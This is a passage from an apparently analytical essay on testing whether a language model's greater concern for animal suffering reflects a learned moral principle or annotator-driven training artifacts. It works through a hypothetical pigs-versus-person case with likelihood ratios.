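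### What would show that a principle is at work

So far the tests have mostly looked for artifacts, and failing to find one is weak evidence of a principle. Four findings would be positive evidence:

1. The view appears after the developers teach the principle, even though they withheld every example from the disputed subject.
2. It survives rewording, a change of the user's opinion and the swapping of sides.
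3. It persists when the investigator retrains without the suspect data.
4. It produces verdicts that follow from the principle and that no group of annotators favours.

The first finding needs its own experiment. The investigator removes everything about animals from the fine-tuning data and the comparisons, then trains two copies of the base model on the same number of examples about people. The first copy's examples teach that equal pain counts equally, whoever feels it, while the second copy's teach something unrelated, such as keeping promises. If only the first copy's answers show more concern for pigs after training, the principle caused the change.

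This withheld-domain test can mislead in two ways. First, the base model has still read about animals, and people who write that all suffering counts often write about animals too, so the first copy may be imitating those authors without applying the principle. Withholding animals from pretraining as well would be expensive. A cheaper check is to describe an invented species that no author has mentioned, once as able to feel pain and once as unable to. Second, if an earlier model wrote some of the training text, the copy may have picked up that model's views through subliminal learning.

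*MoralReason* comes close to this design, since the ethical theories it taught carried over to unfamiliar dilemmas. But a slant can also spread, as it did to the topics that Gaebler and colleagues left out of training, so spreading to a withheld subject is not enough to show that a model learned a principle. The fourth finding is the most useful addition because a principle and a slant eventually lead to different answers.

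### Eliciting moral judgments without human labels

The 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues, mentioned at the start, uses no annotators. Their algorithm gives a base model a set of claims to label true or false, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". The algorithm starts from a few random labels and keeps changing them, searching for the set in which each label is as predictable as possible from the others and no two contradict each other.

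The resulting labels matched people's at least 81% of the time for all four models on a sample from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments. Without the algorithm, the smallest Llama model did little better than guessing. The same model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on everyday cases from a second benchmark, ETHICS, but only from 52% to 60% when it had to judge which of two experiences was more pleasant. Of these tasks, that one is the closest to weighing one creature's suffering against another's.

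These results are weak evidence that a model's moral disagreements with people are principled. Accuracy here means agreement with human labels, so a model can't score higher by catching something that people missed. ETHICS also leaves out cases on which its labellers disagreed, and those are the cases in which a model's disagreement with people would be interesting.

A third test checked whether models affirm 38 human rights for each of 213 groups of people. The base models failed on 11.97% of the statements, the chatbots on 9.85% and the algorithm's labels on 4.1%. A principle of equal rights requires treating groups alike, but the algorithm rewards labels that fit together, so some of this even treatment may come from its design.

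An investigator could add claims about animals to the set. If the labels marked fish farming as wrong, the annotators could not be the only source of the view, though campaign writing in the pretraining text could be. If the labels marked it as acceptable, that would show little, since the search for labels that fit together may favour common opinions over minority ones.

### A model that gives animals more weight than its annotators do

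In an invented case, annotators and a model choose whether to spare one person or some number of pigs an hour of equally severe pain. Half of the annotators choose to spare the pigs once there are 100 of them, while the model does so once there are 10.

The investigator has two explanations. The first is that the model's view is an artifact of annotators rewarding answers that sound concerned, as answers that side with animals tend to. The second is that the model learned from cases about people that equal pain counts equally, and applies this to pigs, though incompletely.

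| Test | If the reward for tone is the cause | If a principle is the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with annotators | More weight on animals | More weight on animals | More weight |
| Rewording; swapping the user's opinion | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Checkpoints | Appears during DPO | Appears during DPO | Appears during DPO |
| Training on each annotator group separately | Appears for every group | Appears for every group | Appears for every group |
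| Swapping political sides | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Reward model, with tone matched | Lead for the animals' side disappears | Lead remains | Lead falls from 0.30 to 0.15 |
| The same pain in a dog and in a rat | Dog counts for more | Both count equally | Dog counts for more |
| Retraining without the comparisons that reward tone | Model switches at about 100 pigs | Model still switches at about 10 | Model switches at 25 |
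| Principle taught in flat prose, animals withheld | No change | More weight on animals | More weight |
| Eating mussels, beef and chicken | Objects to all three | Allows mussels; chicken worse than beef | Allows mussels; chicken worse than beef |

Mussels have no brain and may well feel nothing. A cow provides far more meat than a chicken, so eating chicken makes more animals suffer for the same amount of food. Strict vegetarians among the annotators reject all three foods and the meat-eaters accept all three, so neither group could have directly taught the model the combination in the last row.

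In the first five rows, the two explanations predict the same result. The value of a result for choosing between them depends on the likelihood ratio:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if principle) / P(result if artifact)

Suppose a model with a principle has a 90% chance of staying stable under rewording, and so does a model with a trained taste for concerned answers. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even five stable results in a row would leave even odds between the two explanations unchanged. The test is more useful for checking whether the model has a stable view at all. A model without one might pass only 5% of the time, so passing favours a real lean of some kind by 18 to 1.

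For three of the later tests, the investigator might estimate:

| Result | Chance if principle | Chance if artifact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog counts for more than rat | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| More weight after the principle is taught without animals | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Allows mussels; chicken worse than beef | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |

The ratios multiply to 6, which turns even odds into odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the principle, a probability of 86%. An investigator who had stopped after the dog and the rat would have given the principle a probability of 20%. The chances are estimates, and multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent under each explanation. The calculation also compares only two explanations. A model that imitated animal-welfare writers might pass the last two tests as well, so the investigator should repeat them with invented species.

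Both causes can be at work, so the 86% doesn't settle the question either. Retraining shows how much each contributes. The annotators and the model differ by a factor of 10. When the model is retrained without the comparisons that reward tone, it switches at 25 pigs, which reduces the factor to 4. Removing the same number of comparisons at random leaves the factor at 10. On a log scale, the reward for tone therefore accounts for ln 2.5 / ln 10, or about 40%, of the difference.

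It seems fair to call this 40% an artifact and not to treat the model's figure of 10 as support for weighing pigs so heavily. The remaining 60% behaves mostly like a principle, but the model applies it unevenly, since by its own standard the rat's pain should count as much as the dog's. The soundness of both the principle and the annotators' figure of 100 remains open.

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls situations like this gray cases, in which a suspect cause gives people reason to investigate a belief but doesn't require them to drop it. Here the investigator could ask the annotators why a person's pain should count for so much more. If they answer that people dread pain beforehand and remember it for years, the next step is to give the retrained model that reason and see whether it still switches at 25.
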